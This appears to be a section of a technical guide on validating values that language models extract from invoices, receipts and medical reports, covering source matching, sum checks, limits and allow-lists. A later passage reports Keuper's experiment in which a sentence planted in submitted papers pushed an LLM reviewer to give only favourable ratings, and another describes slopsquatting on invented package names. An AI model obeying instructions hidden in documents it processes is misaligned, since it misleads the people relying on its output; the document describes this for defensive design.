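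Jin and colleagues check a value's position without using a list of labels. Their code finds the nearest word to the left of the value, or above it if there is none, and measures the distance between them. It then compares this position with where the same field appeared on up to 50 similar pages. Layout information made up 49% of the weight in their combined confidence score, while validation rules and agreement with a second model together made up about 12%. Layout helps less with a new supplier, because there may be no similar pages to compare.

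Their results also show that finding a value on the page proves little unless the matching text has the right role. They tested two models on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising orders. Depending on the model and documents, the code found 85–98% of the extracted values on the page, but only 52–64% were correct. By subtraction, at least 33% of values in every test were on the page and still wrong. Some of these errors may be minor, such as extra characters in a company name. Other values had the wrong role, as when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned the time of printing as the date of issue.

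Searching the page's OCR text for the value may expose a mistake if the model read the page as an image, because the OCR is a second reading. If the model read the OCR text instead, a value copied from an error in that text will match exactly, and so will a value that extraction divergence has put in the text.

### Values that match by chance

A quantity of "2" could match a page number, a street address or part of a date. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) therefore divides the match score by the number of equally good matches. A perfect score stays at 1 if the value appears once, but falls to 0.5 with two matches and 0.125 with eight. If exactly one of the eight matches is the true source and all are equally likely, each has a 0.125 chance of being it.

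Gurram also considered dividing by the square root of the number of matches. With eight matches, the score would then be 0.35, which he thinks is too high because matches can be coincidences.

The penalty can wrongly lower the score of a value that a document repeats on purpose. An invoice may print its total both at the top and beside the payment details, and the score would fall to 0.5 even though both places are right. One solution would be to count only places where the label doesn't fit the field.

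A value that can't be matched to the document may still be correct. In Gurram's main test, Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 values from the text of 800 receipts. The figures imply that about 63% of the values matched to a source were correct, compared with about 28% of the unmatched values. Rejecting every unmatched value would have removed many errors but also discarded that correct 28%.

Asking the extraction system for the location of each value would remove the ambiguity if its answers were reliable. *ExtractBench: A Benchmark for Schema-Guided Enterprise Document Extraction* (2026), which is distinct from Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, reports how often several products returned both the right value and the right location. The best scored 84.9 out of 100 for naming the page but only 46.4 for identifying the exact words, and a page number does little to distinguish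 a subtotal from a total a few lines away.

### Source matching in 1,342 heart reports

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography* (Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues, 2026) tested source matching on 1,342 Portuguese hospital reports. The models had to extract two blood-pressure ratios for each of five groups of arteries. These ratios help cardiologists decide whether to open a narrowed artery. Doctors usually measure only a few, so 86.4% of the fields should have been left empty.

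After extraction, code discarded any value it could not find in the report. The team measured *precision*, the share of filled fields that should have contained a value, and *recall*, the share of actual measurements whose fields the model filled. The table gives results for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, before and after this check.

| How GPT-OSS produced its answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
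| Free output, no examples in the prompt | 0.871 → 0.870 | 0.884 → 0.879 |
| Constrained output, no examples | 0.657 → 0.858 | 0.803 → 0.739 |
| Constrained output, ordinary examples | 0.605 → 0.805 | 0.868 → 0.695 |
| Constrained output, implausible examples and a range filter | 0.706 → 0.820 | 0.852 → 0.810 |

Morgado and colleagues report in their abstract that source matching brought no significant improvement. That description fits the free output, where precision changed by no more than 0.001 and recall fell by 0.004 to 0.006 across four models and three kinds of prompt.

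Under constrained decoding, GPT-OSS filled many fields that should have been empty, even though the schema allowed empty values. Source matching removed many of these false entries but also discarded real measurements. It helped Llama and Mistral much less, raising precision by at most 0.06. Without examples, GPT-OSS scored higher on both measures with unconstrained output and no source matching than with constrained output and source matching, so the matching was mostly correcting errors that the constraint had introduced.

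Some rows in the study's tables are identical for different models, which suggests copying mistakes, though none of the rows above are among them.

The code discarded some correct values because the models had silently fixed typing errors, so a search of the report for the corrected number found nothing. For example, a doctor had written ",93" and the model returned 0.93. Other reports contained "089", "0, 75" and "0,0.93", which the models read as 0.89, 0.75 and 0.93.

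Better normalisation would save some of these values. Jin and colleagues' number rule reads ",93" and "0,0.93" correctly, and "0, 75" if the code treats the two pieces as one value, but it would still fail on "089". Sending an unmatched value to a person, along with the nearest text in the report, would be safer than deleting it.

A silent correction can also be wrong. Morgado and colleagues list one report with ",099", which the model returned as 0.099. The doctor may well have meant 0,99 and misplaced the comma. A check that the value is between 0 and 1 would accept either number.

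The team also tried discarding values outside the known range, but only together with a prompt whose examples contained deliberately implausible values. In free output, the effect depended on the layout of the template the model filled in. With the main layout, the combination changed precision and recall by at most 0.005 compared with ordinary examples. With a second layout, which grouped the fields by artery, Mistral's precision fell from 0.575 to 0.300, Llama's rose from 0.608 to 0.791, and GPT-OSS's hardly changed. With constrained output and no source match, the combination raised GPT-OSS's precision from 0.605 to 0.706 and lowered its recall from 0.868 to 0.852. Because the prompt and the filter changed at the same time, the filter may account for only part of these differences.

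### Adding up the amounts

Checking the arithmetic across fields can catch a number that the model copied from the wrong line of the document. If the model returns a subtotal of €4,000.00, tax of €800.00 and a total of €4,000.00, the check fails because the subtotal and tax add up to €4,800.00. The check works only if the schema asks for all three amounts.

Hemmer and colleagues skip an equation when one of its fields is empty, so a model that returns fewer values undergoes fewer checks. Their code also calculates some missing values from the others. If it calculates a missing total from the line items, the sum will match, but that match is not evidence that the values are correct. Jin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by recording separately whether a check applied and whether the value passed it.

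These checks must tolerate small rounding differences. Hemmer and colleagues allow 0.5%, which is €24 on the worked invoice and more than rounding should require. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) instead includes the rounding amount as its own term in the equation. The extractor it tested passed 93% of such consistency checks. Larger tables provide more equations to check. In the government accounts that *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) covers, columns must add up to totals at several levels, so a failed sum also narrows down where the error is.

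Hemmer and colleagues trained a small model, Ministral-8B, on one set of receipts and tested it on others from the same collection. It got 74 of every 100 receipts entirely right. The format check and a search for each value in the text rejected none. The reported percentages imply that an arithmetic check then rejected 15, of which 12 contained an error and three were entirely right. The other 14 receipts with errors passed all three checks.

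On a harder collection, the text search alone rejected 39 of every 100 receipts, including about five whose extracted values were all correct. Three-quarters of the receipts that passed every check still had an error in their extracted values. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but many fields, such as an item's name, do not appear in any equation that could check them.

A sum check may also fail because of the document. Apart from the confusion over points and commas, the correctly labelled receipts that failed did so because a discount appeared only as a percentage, part of the receipt was unreadable, or the shop had made an adding error.

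Amounts can also add up correctly when they are all wrong in the same way. If software drops the decimal point from every amount on the example invoice, 400,000 plus 80,000 still equals 480,000. The line items in Li's misleading spreadsheet added up for the same reason.

### Putting the dates in order

An invoice should not fall due before its date of issue, so comparing the two dates catches the error if a model has swapped them. The comparison doesn't catch a wrong date that still fits the sequence. In the insurance claim where the accident happened "yesterday", a sensible rule would require the incident date to fall between the policy's start date and the submission date, inclusive. If the model wrongly returns either of those dates as the incident date, the error passes the check.

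In medical records, whether a value belongs to the right drug and time matters more than the order of events. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) splits summaries and patient records into statements with four parts: the thing described, the attribute, the value and the time. Code can then compare a summary's dose of metoprolol on discharge with the corresponding entry in the record. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, the checks reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. The method needs far more language processing, including software that recognises medical terms, than comparing two invoice dates.

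### The four cases

Assume that the model returns every other field on the worked invoice correctly and that the dates are in order.

| Check | Lost decimal point | Subtotal taken for total | Replaced account | Raised price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and format | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| IBAN check digits | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Source match without punctuation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
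| Source match as a number | **Caught** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Source match with the label "Total" | **Caught** | **Caught** | Passes | Passes |
| Subtotal plus tax equals total | **Caught** | **Caught** | Passes | Passes |
| Date order | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Both honest errors fail at least two checks, so they can still be caught if one check is wrong. Both frauds pass every check. Răduță and colleagues argue that the share of errors escaping a system is the product of the shares each layer misses, but having several layers doesn't help when they all miss the same fraud.

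Source matching only compares the extracted value with the document, so it cannot detect that the document itself is false. If an attacker puts their own IBAN on an invoice where the supplier's should be, next to the label "IBAN", the extracted value will match.

More precise matching would not help, because an honest supplier that had changed banks could send an identical invoice. The buyer therefore faces the dilemma from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof.

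Checking the arithmetic has the same weakness, because whoever writes the invoice chooses all the amounts. The supplier who raised the price can adjust the unit prices so that the line items add up. To question the price, the buyer needs information from outside the invoice, such as the supplier's earlier prices.

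## Setting upper and lower limits

A limit check compares an extracted value with a number that the buyer chose before the invoice arrived. An attacker may guess the number but cannot change it by rewriting the invoice. A *hard limit* blocks the value, while a *soft limit* raises a warning that a person may override.

Statistical offices make a similar distinction. National Records of Scotland's *Edit and Imputation* defines hard edits for the census as rules that flag impossible or highly implausible answers, such as a person under 17 driving to work. Soft edits flag answers that are rare but plausible, such as a person under 45 being retired. The office accepts that hard edits may flag a few genuine answers, because the vast majority of what they flag are errors.

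### Four sources of a limit

| Source | Example on an invoice | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or logical impossibility | The tax is larger than the total | Hard |
| Policy or authority | Software may approve payments only up to €10,000 | Hard for the software, though an authorised person may approve more |
| History of all suppliers | 99.9% of past invoices were below €60,000 | Usually soft |
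| History of one supplier | This supplier's bills normally fall between €1,400 and €7,600 | Soft |

An impossible value is wrong no matter who sent the invoice. A bill for €12,000 may be correct, but software authorized only up to €10,000 must stop and pass it to someone who can approve it. Past invoices can only show that a value is unusual, and a supplier that wins a large order will legitimately exceed its past range.

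A soft limit alone lets someone release any amount with one careless click, so it needs a hard limit above it. For example, a clerk could confirm a total between €7,600 and €50,000 from this supplier, but anything higher would stay blocked until someone with more authority dealt with it.

A value can exceed every past result and still be correct. For *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to extract measurements of solar cells from research papers. Their code discards values that break the Shockley–Queisser limit, a theoretical maximum for cells with a single light-absorbing layer. To keep out cells with several such layers, it also discards any cell with an efficiency of at least 27.5% or a voltage of at least 1.56 V. These two cutoffs are empirical, and the team's own data show voltage losses shrinking by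 about 25 millivolts a year with no sign of stopping, so the filter could one day discard a genuine record.

### A ceiling for one supplier

A common formula for this supplier's ceiling uses the median of its 24 past invoices, €4,500, and their median absolute deviation, €600:

4,500 + 3.5 × 600 / 0.6745 ≈ €7,613

The 0.6745 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median. Dividing €600 by 0.6745 therefore gives an estimated standard deviation of about €890. The 3.5 is a widely used limit on how many standard deviations an invoice may lie from the median. Subtracting from the median instead of adding to it gives a lower limit of about €1,387.

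The same rule can be written as a score, 0.6745 × (total − 4,500) / 600, with a warning for any score above 3.5 or below −3.5.

| Case | Total returned | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total | €4,800.00 | 0.3 | Passes |
| Lost decimal point | €480,000 | 534.5 | **Caught** |
| Subtotal taken for total | €4,000.00 | −0.6 | Passes |
| Replaced account | €4,800.00 | 0.3 | Passes |
| Raised price | €5,900.00 | 1.6 | Passes |
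| German 4.800,00 read as 4.80 | €4.80 | −5.1 | **Caught** |

The supplier's history exposes a lost decimal point even if the subtotal and tax have lost theirs too, which the sum check would miss.

A simpler rule uses the mean and the standard deviation, but a single odd invoice can make its upper limit far too high. Suppose that 23 of 24 past invoices average €4,500 with a standard deviation of €890, and the other is for a one-off order of €48,000. Including that order raises the mean to about €6,300 and the standard deviation to about €8,900. An upper limit 3.5 standard deviations above the mean then rises from about €7,600 to €37,500, so a false bill for €30,000 would pass. The median and the median absolute deviation hardly change, because they depend on the order of the values, so one extreme value has the same effect whether it is €8,000 or €8 million.

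The robust rule is too sensitive when more than half of a supplier's bills are identical, as with rent or a subscription. The median absolute deviation is then zero, so the ceiling equals the usual bill and a rise of one cent triggers a warning. Setting a minimum spread, such as 5% of the median, avoids this.

### False alarms and room for fraud

The ceiling of €7,613 leaves about €2,800 above the true bill of €4,800, and a dishonest supplier could take that much on every invoice. A lower cut-off leaves less room but stops more honest bills:

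| Cut-off | Ceiling | Room above €4,800 | Honest bills stopped per 10,000 | Raised price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | €5,834 | €1,034 | 668 | **Caught** |
| 2.5 | €6,724 | €1,924 | 62 | Passes |
| 3.5 | €7,613 | €2,813 | 2 | Passes |

The false alarm figures assume that the supplier's bills follow a bell curve with a median of €4,500 and a standard deviation of €890. Real bills tend to include a few large ones, so the ceiling would probably stop more legitimate bills than estimated, especially at the higher cut-offs. Applying the formula to the logarithms of the amounts often helps.

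To catch the raised price, the buyer would need a limit below about 1.57. At 1.5, the buyer would question roughly one in 15 legitimate invoices, and the supplier could still overcharge by €1,000. A limit on single invoices therefore catches large errors well, but it only caps the loss from careful fraud. Lowering the limit enough to catch this kind of fraud probably costs more in wasted checks than it saves, unless each invoice is worth a great deal.

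### Limits on totals over a period

A limit on single amounts doesn't limit the total, because people can split a large amount into smaller ones, and they don't always do so to evade the limit. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, describes a case at Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London-based broker. In May 2018, a client wanted the firm to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares at the same closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a limit of €20 million per order, so staff split it into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares. Only the first reached the exchange before the closing auction ended. Without a matching sale, it pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

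A dishonest supplier could bill €12,000 of invented work as three €4,000 invoices, each far below the ceiling. Adding up the supplier's invoices over the last 30 days would expose the extra €12,000. A rolling period works better than a calendar month, because a supplier could split the total between two months by sending some invoices on the 31st and the rest on the 1st.

Limiting the yearly total also leaves less room for small, repeated overcharges. If the 24 invoices cover one year and their amounts are independent, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of invoices, which gives √24 × 890, or about €4,360. The yearly ceiling is then 24 × 4,500 + 3.5 × 4,360, or about €123,000. If every invoice reached its individual ceiling of €7,613, the total would be almost €183,000.

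If the supplier added €1,100 to every bill, the average would rise to €5,600, and the total would not pass the yearly ceiling until the 23rd bill. A better check compares the running total with a ceiling for the bills received so far, which is 4,500*n* + 3.5 × 890 × √*n* after *n* bills. If the bills were otherwise average, the total would pass this ceiling at the ninth bill, when the buyer had overpaid €9,900, compared with €25,300 by the 23rd.

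This formula would also flag a legitimate price rise, and busy seasons make bills less independent than the formula requires. Testing after every bill makes a false alarm more likely. Because *n* is the number of bills, each extra invoice raises the ceiling, so the running total cannot replace the 30-day limit as a defence against splitting.

### When accepted values move the limit

A limit based on past invoices has to be updated as prices change, but if the system automatically adds every accepted invoice to the history, a supplier can gradually raise the limit through small price increases.

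Suppose the buyer calculates the ceiling from the last 24 invoices, and the supplier raises each bill by 2%, starting from €4,800. The 24th increase brings the bill to about €7,720, above the original ceiling of €7,613. The bill still passes because the earlier increases are now in the history and have raised the ceiling. Once the history contains only raised invoices, the median is about €6,150 and the ceiling is about €9,900. The ceiling rises faster than the median because the steady increases also spread the values out.

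The buyer can slow this down by keeping an older baseline, such as last year's median, and requiring a person to approve any large departure from it. Inflation will eventually make an old baseline trigger false alarms, so someone has to review it from time to time. The buyer can also add a value to the history only if independent evidence, such as a matching order, supports it.

*DynaContext* (Yu, Stanley Paul and Mayer, 2026) describes a system that applies a similar rule when extracting the specifications of electronic components. The system stores past extractions as examples for later prompts only after a person has accepted or corrected them. Approval by a second language model is not enough. The same rule would suit a history of prices, although Yu and colleagues did not measure how the stored examples affect quality over successive rounds of review.

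People also loosen limits by hand and forget to review the change. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by 5%. Staff raised this to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and according to the Prudential Regulation Authority nobody reviewed it for more than two years. Between January 2020 and February 2021, the firm's traders made 985 changes to a limit on maximum order value without the approval that its policy required. Temporary changes should therefore have an end date, and people should not be able to change the limits that control their own work.

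### Suppliers with little or no history

The formula works badly with only a few invoices. If a new supplier has sent bills for €4,400, €4,500 and €4,520, the median absolute deviation is €20 and the ceiling is €4,604, so a legitimate bill for €4,800 would trigger a warning. With three other invoices, the ceiling could be far too high.

Until a supplier has enough history, the buyer can use a limit based on similar suppliers. The United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994), a collection of methods for checking survey data, describes ranges that vary by group, such as a rule that a "large farm operation" must have more than 500 acres. A buyer could set one range for office supplies and another for building work. The category should come from the buyer's records, since otherwise a supplier could change its limit by choosing a different category.

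A group limit has to fit both the smallest and the largest member, so it is loose. It makes sense to combine it with a low policy limit, so that software can pay a new supplier only small amounts and a person approves the rest. Otherwise a fraudster could avoid the tight limits on established suppliers by posing as a new supplier.

### Mistakes of unit or currency

Code has to convert amounts to a common currency before it applies any limit. A bill for ¥480,000 might be ordinary for a Japanese supplier, but one for €480,000 would not be. Limits catch a currency mistake only when the exchange rate is far from 1. If a model returns $4,800 as €4,800, the difference is small enough to stay within the supplier's normal range, so code also has to check the currency against the one the supplier usually bills in.

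Yu and colleagues catch cruder mistakes by rejecting any value whose unit is the wrong type for the field, such as a resistance in volts. This check misses millivolts recorded as volts, because both are units of voltage, but a range check can catch the error. If a model returns a solar cell's 1,100 millivolts as 1,100 volts, the value is about 700 times Shabih and colleagues' upper limit.

The size of an error can also suggest its cause. The €480,000 total is about 107 times the supplier's median, which suggests that a decimal point is missing before the last two digits. A factor near 1,000 suggests that the value came from a table with amounts in thousands. The software can show the possible cause to the person who checks the invoice, but it should not divide the total by 100 and pay the result, because an unusual total may be correct.

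### Why a range in the prompt is not a limit

Developers often write the permitted range into the model's instructions. The model may follow it, but nothing forces it to.

An older experiment shows how often this can fail. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, asked ten models to review 1,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The prompt listed the permitted overall ratings, which were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, but the schema required only a whole number. The table gives the share of ratings outside the list:

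| Model | Ratings outside the permitted set |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Mistral Medium | 0% |

The most common invalid rating was 4. It is a whole number between 1 and 10, so it satisfied the schema and would also have passed a simple range check.

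These models date from 2025 or earlier, and half of them followed the list, so current models probably break such instructions much less often. The best recent figure is for a related failure, breaking the schema, which GPT-5.6 still did in 1.2% of Brach and colleagues' calls. Ordinary code can reject every forbidden rating with almost no extra work, so there is little reason to rely on the prompt.

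Another option is to put the permitted values in the schema, so that constrained decoding prevents any others. This can hide mistakes, because a model that would have answered 4 now has to answer 3 or 5, and nobody sees that it misunderstood the scale. That may be acceptable for ratings, but for a tax rate or a diagnosis code it is safer to include an "other" option and send those cases to a person.

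Checking values against a permitted set also doesn't stop an attacker who chooses a permitted value. When Keuper added a sentence asking for high scores to each paper, GPT-5 mini's share of favourable ratings rose from 54% to 100%, and all its ratings were on the permitted list. The models that gave ratings outside the list were mostly the same ones that were unaffected by the added sentence, so a model's ability to keep to a range is not evidence that it will resist manipulation.

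### Edit rules in official statistics

Census and survey offices faced these problems long before language models existed, because people make mistakes on forms and clerks make more when they type them in. The United Nations volume describes the range check as the simplest kind of rule, such as requiring an age above 0 and below 120. Clinical databases use range checks too. For example, a Mini-Mental State Examination score of 35 must be wrong because the scale ends at 30. Morgado and colleagues also use a range filter for coronary reports.

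The volume also describes *inliers*, which are values within the limits that look suspicious because they hardly change. The US Department of Agriculture tested for them in its data on slaughtered hogs. The number of animals might stay about the same from week to week, but their total weight should vary. If it doesn't, someone may have copied last week's figure. An invoice that repeats last month's total to the cent could be a duplicate, although a repeated total would be normal for rent.

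Rules that connect several fields raise a harder question, because a failure shows that something is wrong but not which field to blame. Ivan Fellegi of Statistics Canada and David Holt of the University of Southampton published an answer in 1976, which the volume reprints. They write each rule as a combination that must not occur:

1. Age 0–14 and ever married.
2. Not now married and spouse of the head of household.

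A record might describe a married person aged 0–14 who is the spouse of the head of household. This breaks rule 1. Changing "married" to "single" would fix that but break rule 2, because a single person cannot be the head's spouse. Together, the two rules imply that nobody aged 0–14 can be the head's spouse. The record breaks this implied rule as well as rule 1, and both involve age, so changing the age alone can repair it.

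Fellegi and Holt's method derives such implied rules and then looks for the smallest set of fields that includes at least one from every broken rule, because one mistake is more likely than several. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, an article in Statistics Canada's journal, reports that most automatic editing in official statistics still follows this principle.

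The method works well on the example invoice when the model returns €4,000 as the subtotal, €800 as the tax and €4,000 as the total. Two rules are that subtotal plus tax equals total and that tax is 20% of the subtotal. Together they imply that the total is 1.2 times the subtotal and six times the tax. The values break the sum rule and both implied rules, and the total is the only field in all three. Changing it to €4,800 satisfies every rule, so the method finds both the wrong field and the right value.

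The principle is less useful when one mistake affects two fields. If the model swaps the subtotal and the total, repairing the invoice takes at least two changes. Changing any two of the three amounts will work, so there are three equally small corrections and only one is right. Statistics Netherlands found a similar problem when it edited the same business data by hand and by computer. Its human editors sometimes corrected a record by swapping related costs and revenues, which the automatic method avoided because it counted a swap as two changes.

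Statistical offices often replace a doubtful value automatically, for example with one from a similar record. They can tolerate some wrong replacements because they publish totals and averages. A buyer pays each invoice separately, so it should treat the calculated €4,800 as a suggestion for the person who checks the document.

### The Citigroup trading error of May 2022

An error at Citigroup Global Markets on 2 May 2022 shows what can happen when most limits are soft. A person, not a language model, typed a correct number into the wrong field, which is the same kind of mistake as taking a subtotal for a total. The account below comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which fined the firm £33.9 million, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK firms behave in markets and fined it £27.8 million.

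According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit of the index was worth more than $7,600, so the system created $444 billion of orders across 349 stocks.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
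| Stopped by hard limits | 58 | $248bn |
| Released after the trader overrode the warnings | 291 | $196bn |
| Refused because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

The hard limits allowed at most $2 billion or 200 million shares in any one stock. They worked as designed and stopped more than half of the value. But the $2 billion limit was about 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader intended to sell, and the firm later cut it to $250 million.

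Everything else went to a single pop-up window with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 came from hard limits and the rest from soft ones. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once, then clicked "OK" on a confirmation that showed a remaining value of about $196 billion. The section on human review explains why people override warnings so readily.

An algorithm was due to sell the shares gradually over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed and cancelled the orders 14 minutes after the pop-up, by which time the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

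A hard limit on the whole basket would have stopped all of it. The FCA says such a limit also reduces the risk of deliberate abuse of the system. The firm's New York desk had used a hard limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the London desk had only a soft limit of $100 million. The $4 billion limit was loose, at about 69 times the intended sale, but it would still have caught the error, which multiplied the value by more than 7,600. A hard limit on a payment run can also be loose and still catch a lost decimal point. If a run normally pays out €200,000, a limit of €400,000 would stop one that included the €480,000 invoice.

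The soft limit on the basket did trigger, but according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, its warning appeared at the bottom of the list and gave no amount, only a message that the system could not find the total because market data were missing. The same missing data had already misled the trader on the order screen. Without a price for the index, the software used −1, multiplied it by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the sale the trader had intended.

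Software that checks invoices can fail in the same way. If the exchange rate is unavailable and the code uses 1 instead, a bill for 4,800 Kuwaiti dinars, worth well over €10,000, would count as €4,800 and fall within the supplier's ceiling. When the software lacks the data to calculate a limit, it should hold the invoice.

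## Checking names, accounts and codes against known lists

A *known-entity list*, or allow-list, is a maintained list of the suppliers, accounts, codes or addresses that software may accept. The software refuses or holds anything else. It is safer for the software to look up a stored record using the extracted value, and send that record's data to the downstream system, than to check only that the value is on the list.

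On the worked invoice, the software uses the supplier's tax number or name to find the supplier's record, and pays the account stored there. It never pays an account number taken from the invoice, and only compares that number with the record:

| Supplier on the list? | Account on the invoice | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Same as the one on file | Pays the account on file |
| Yes | None | Pays the account on file |
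| Yes | Different from the one on file | Holds the invoice |
| No | Any | Holds the invoice |

This stops an attacker from redirecting a payment by replacing the account number on an invoice, because the software won't send money to the printed number. It also keeps the payment from going to the wrong account if the model misreads a digit of the real number.

If the account number on an invoice differs from the one on file, a person needs to look into it, even though the software could ignore the difference and pay the account on file. The supplier may have closed its old account, or sold the invoice to a finance company that now collects the payment. If a criminal changed the number, they may have broken into the supplier's mailbox, and the supplier will want to know.

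An attacker can still influence which record the software finds, but gains little from it. For example, if a fake invoice had the real supplier's name and tax number, the money would go to the real supplier.

Looking up the supplier does not catch the raised price, because the supplier is genuine, the account matches, and a supplier list contains no prices. A purchase order recording the agreed €4,800.00 would catch it. The lookup also misses both honest errors, which affect only the total.

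### Finding the right record

The software can look for the supplier in four steps:

1. Convert the name to lower case, remove punctuation and extra spaces, and write legal forms in one way, so that "G.m.b.H." becomes "gmbh". The legal form should stay in the name, because Keller Druck GmbH and Keller Druck AG may be different companies.
2. Search for a stable identifier, such as a tax number or company registration number, and accept only an exact match. If the identifier isn't on the list, or belongs to a different record from the name, hold the invoice.
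3. If the invoice has no identifier, search for an exact match with a listed name or an approved alias, such as a trading name.
4. If that fails too, search for similar names.

A common measure of similarity is edit distance, the number of single letters that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one name into another. Imagine that a buyer has two printers on its list, Keller Druck GmbH and Kellner Druck GmbH, whose names are one edit apart. The table shows what happens to five invoices without tax numbers if the software picks the closest listed name within a set number of edits:

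| Name on the invoice | Real sender | Exact match only | Up to 1 edit | Up to 2 edits | Up to 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELLER DRUCK G.m.b.H. | Keller | Keller | Keller | Keller | Keller |
| Keler Druck GmbH | Keller | Held | Keller | Keller | Keller |
| Kelner Druck GmbH | Kellner | Held | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Keller Druckerei GmbH | Keller | Held | Held | Held | Keller |
| Müller Druck GmbH | Müller (not listed) | Held | Held | **Keller** | **Keller** |

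With exact matching, the software holds three invoices from listed suppliers. Allowing up to four edits lets it match two of them, but it then also mistakes Müller for Keller. No single edit limit works for all five invoices, because Keller's trading name is four edits from its listed name, while Müller's name is only two edits from that listed name. "Kelner" is equally close to both printers, so software that settles ties by taking the first record could pay the wrong one.

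A sensible rule is to accept a close match automatically only if another field confirms it, such as an account number on the invoice that matches the one on file. Müller's invoice would fail this check because it shows Müller's account, not Keller's. If no other field confirms the match, a person should choose from the closest names, with "none of these" as an option.

### Look-alikes, duplicates and old entries

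Some characters look identical but have different codes. If a Cyrillic "е" replaces a Latin "e" in "Keller", the name looks right but fails an exact match. Standard Unicode normalisation doesn't fix this, because it doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of confusable characters that code can use to find such characters.

A look-alike name is more dangerous in the supplier list than on an invoice. On an invoice it does little harm, because the software either holds the invoice or finds the real supplier's record. But if an attacker gets a second "Keller Druck GmbH" added to the list with one Cyrillic letter, a clerk will see two names that look identical, one of them with the attacker's account. The software should therefore convert look-alike letters to a common form before it compares a new entry with the existing ones, and reject the entry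 if it matches one.

Accidental duplicates also cause trouble. Two clerks may each create a record for the same supplier, and when the supplier changes banks, someone may update only one record. If a name matches two records, the software should hold the invoice. Duplicates also split a supplier's history, so a 30-day limit on its invoices might count only half of them.

Entries go out of date as well. Suppliers merge or close, and ICD-10-CM, the set of diagnosis codes used in the United States, gets a new edition every October. A claim that arrives in November for treatment in September has to be checked against the old edition.

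### Valid codes that are wrong

A value can be on the list and still be wrong for the document. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (Brens, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to turn doctors' notes into standard patient records. For each condition or drug in a note, the system finds up to ten candidates in each of several medical code lists and adds them to the prompt. The prompt includes instructions not to invent codes and to give a description without a code if no candidate is right.

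In 20 notes, the system made these errors:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Missed a condition, drug or other entity | 17 |
| Chose a code with the wrong level of detail | 12 |
| Linked two items wrongly, such as a dose and a drug | 8 |
| Broke the schema | 3 |
| Invented an entity | 2 |

Wrong but valid codes outnumbered invented entities by six to one. For example, one note read "Type 2 diabetes mellitus with neuropathy", and a model working without the candidates returned 73211009, the code for diabetes in general. The code for type 2 diabetes is 44054006. Both codes are on the list, so a membership check accepts either.

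The exact counts are weak evidence. The sample is small, and the researchers, who are not clinical experts, marked the notes themselves. The captions of two of the paper's results tables describe their figures as placeholders awaiting experiments. The error table's caption does not, but it is hard to know how much to trust that table's figures. The pattern is still plausible, because checking values against a list can only remove those that are not on it.

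Looking up the official description of each code can help reviewers catch errors. Most people wouldn't recognize the code 73211009, but if the software shows its description, "diabetes mellitus", beside the note's "Type 2 diabetes mellitus", they can easily see that the type is missing. Checking against a list doesn't find entities that the model failed to extract.

### Package names that anyone can register

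Being on a list proves even less if anyone can add an entry. Programmers install packages of shared code by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register one of these names and upload malware under it. This attack is called *slopsquatting*, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

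Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, almost 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. About six months later, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%), and at least one of those packages contained malware.

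That is a small share, but registering a name is free and requires only an email address, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Once the attacker has registered the name, a check that the package exists will pass. Buyers can make the same mistake with suppliers. A valid tax number or company register entry proves that a company exists, but fraudsters can register companies too.

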